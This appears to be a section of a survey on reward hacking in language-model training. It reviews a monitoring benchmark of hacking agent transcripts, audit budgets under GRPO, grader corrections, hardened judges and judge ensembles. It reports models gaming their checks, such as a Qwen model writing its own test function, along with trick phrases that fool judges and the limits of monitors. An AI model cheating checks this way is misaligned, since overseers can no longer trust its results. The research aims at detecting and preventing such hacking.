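For an agent that works for hours, labelling an accepted output can mean reading a very long transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tests how well language models do this. Its benchmark, Meta's HackBench, contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, each with at least one hack. The median transcript has 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one command that is part of a hack. The monitoring model has to identify such commands by number.

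| Monitor | Flagged commands that were hacks | Hacking commands found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

F1 combines the other two columns and is high only if both are. All figures are averages over transcripts, and the table shows four of the eight models tested.

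Only 41 of the transcripts contain hacks that agents came up with themselves. For the other 128, a language model inserted a hack into an honest transcript and adjusted the later results to match. GPT-5.6 Sol did the initial screening for the agents' own hacks, so the benchmark omits any it missed, and monitors may do worse in practice. The benchmark also has no honest transcripts, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag one.

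A model can therefore help people decide where to look, but a developer who relies on its labels alone will probably underestimate q, so people should also read some of the transcripts it clears. Li and colleagues note that monitoring a model's written reasoning can catch hacking but becomes fragile if training optimises against the monitor. This is a reason to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward.

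### Spending a fixed labelling budget

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to correct the reward when a reliable check is too expensive to run on every output. A cheap grader scores all outputs, and a strong one checks a fixed fraction of those that pass. The method starts with the groups of outputs with the fewest passes and checks every pass in one group before moving to the next, until it reaches the limit on checks for that step.

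This order makes sense because GRPO gives a pass a larger advantage when fewer outputs in its group pass. In a group of 16, a false pass has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass and 0.56 if 12 outputs pass. Checking a group with few passes therefore removes more reinforcement per label. Checks in these groups also found more hacks early in training, with 55% to 63% of labels catching one, compared with 44% to 46% in groups chosen at random.

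The reward for a caught hack matters as much as the choice of groups. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a pass gets a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure gets 0.5. Suppose the only passes in a group are four hacks. If each caught hack gets 0.5, all outputs in the group have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead give each caught hack −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above one. This exactly reverses the advantages the outputs would have had if the hacks had counted as passes, so the update makes the hacks less likely.

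The method was tested on LeetCode programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could cheat by writing its own test function. About 24% of outputs were hacks at the start. Each run lasted 40 steps, and the budget was a third of the passing outputs.

| Outputs that the strong grader checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single outputs | 46–56% |
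| Random groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | Close to 0% |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also used only about half as many labels as the random methods, because the number of passes fell as hacking disappeared. A budget of 20% of passes was still enough, but with a budget of 10%, hacks made up 40% and 45% of late outputs in two runs. When caught hacks earned only the failure reward, hacks still made up 46% of outputs after checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step.

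Removing the hacks didn't detectably improve accuracy on new LeetCode problems compared with random groups. On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, the method used 28% of the labels needed by a run that checked every pass, and its accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of that run's. A competing method that reweighted random checks also suppressed hacking on the puzzle, but its accuracy was 8 to 12 points lower. In one of the competing method's runs, almost a quarter of answers to new problems were unreadable, nearly all because they hit the length limit. The measures of hacking and correctness during training did not show this, so answer length should be plotted separately.

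All the runs were short and began when hacking was already common. Li and colleagues also assume that the strong grader is reliable, but if it makes errors, training will push the policy towards them. Once the grader's verdicts affect the reward, it can no longer serve as the independent evaluation. Labels from groups with few passes overstate q for the whole run, so the developer still needs a random sample to estimate q.

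### Matching the correction to the error

A correction that works against one kind of error can have no effect on another. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

| Correction | Reduces | Leaves | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on divergence | Errors that require a large change in the policy | Errors that are already common | In training |
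| Noise-corrected gradient | Random errors, or rejected formats, at known rates | Tricks and wrong answer keys | In training, but not against tricks |
| Stronger grader | Mistakes that only the weaker grader makes | Requirements missing from the criteria | In training |
| Hardened judge | Exploits already found | New exploits | One method in training, another only offline |
| Ensemble | Mistakes that differ between judges | Mistakes that judges share | Reward models in training, language-model judges mostly offline |
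| Labels on accepted outputs | Errors that the labeller recognises | Errors that the labeller misses | In training, on small models |

**Limits on divergence.** Moya and colleagues show that if a policy's average KL divergence from the starting policy is K, its share of accepted errors can differ from the starting policy's by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of 10 percentage points, and 0.5 nats allows 50. The same bound applies to correct outputs, so a limit that keeps errors from rising by more than 10 points also limits improvement to 10 points. The limit restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction, and pulling the policy back towards its starting point can bring back errors that training had made rarer. When errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may not restrain the score at all, as an earlier section explained.

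**Noise-corrected gradients.** A developer who knows both error rates can replace each reward with (reward − FPR)/J, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR, so that the average reward is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. With an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 5%, a pass counts as 1.05 and a failure as −0.02. GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel this change, so the methods that Gupta and Joshi survey correct the advantages after normalisation instead.

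One version of the correction needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejected outputs to a small model. Where the checker rejected certain answer formats, this raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers and reward models, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 6.7 points. It failed when errors in the answer keys followed the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. It also can't remove the incentive to trick the checker, because a successful trick and a correct answer both pass and receive the same corrected value.

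More accurate graders can improve training, but the gains vary. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, consulting a small language model whenever a rule-based checker rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. A checker that was far better than Math-Verify at classifying answers improved training by only 0.8 points. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was at the start, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

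Using a trusted grader only occasionally may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty grader with a perfect one. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the perfect grader every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger word.

**Hardened judges.** A developer can harden a judge by fine-tuning it on inputs that have fooled it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time. Another method, which teaches the judge to reject answers that break off early, reduced acceptance of known trick phrases to 0.1%, but only in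 offline tests.

### Ensembles and shared error

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of mistakes that only some of them make. Suppose four judges score answers out of 10, and two poor answers each deserve a 5. The first contains a phrase that fools one judge, so it scores 9, 5, 5 and 5, an average of 6. The second has a flaw that no judge notices, so all four give it a 7. A third answer that deserves and receives 6.5 ranks above the first but below the second. Because the judges agree on the second answer, checking for disagreement would not reveal the error.

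Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the general case. If each of m judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [1/m + ρ × (m − 1)/m].

As m grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the second approaches ρ. Averaging the m judges reduces error as much as averaging m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table shows how far the average score overstates true quality when a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good outputs, assuming normal errors, σ = 1 and ρ of either 0 or 0.5.

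| Judges | Overstatement, ρ = 0 | Overstatement, ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent independent judges, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 1.83 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.78 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, a hundred judges are less useful than two independent ones, and the first four provide most of the available benefit.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were two points better. Measuring the shared error therefore requires an outside standard. One additional judge is a poor standard because its own random errors look like errors shared by all the other judges. Comparing the ensemble with two outside standards avoids this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of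 the judges' errors.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Five judges then chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and none of the more elaborate weightings clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models. Afrin and Shihab's only training experiment tested using the judges' disagreement to choose training data, but with three runs per method it was too small to show whether this helped.
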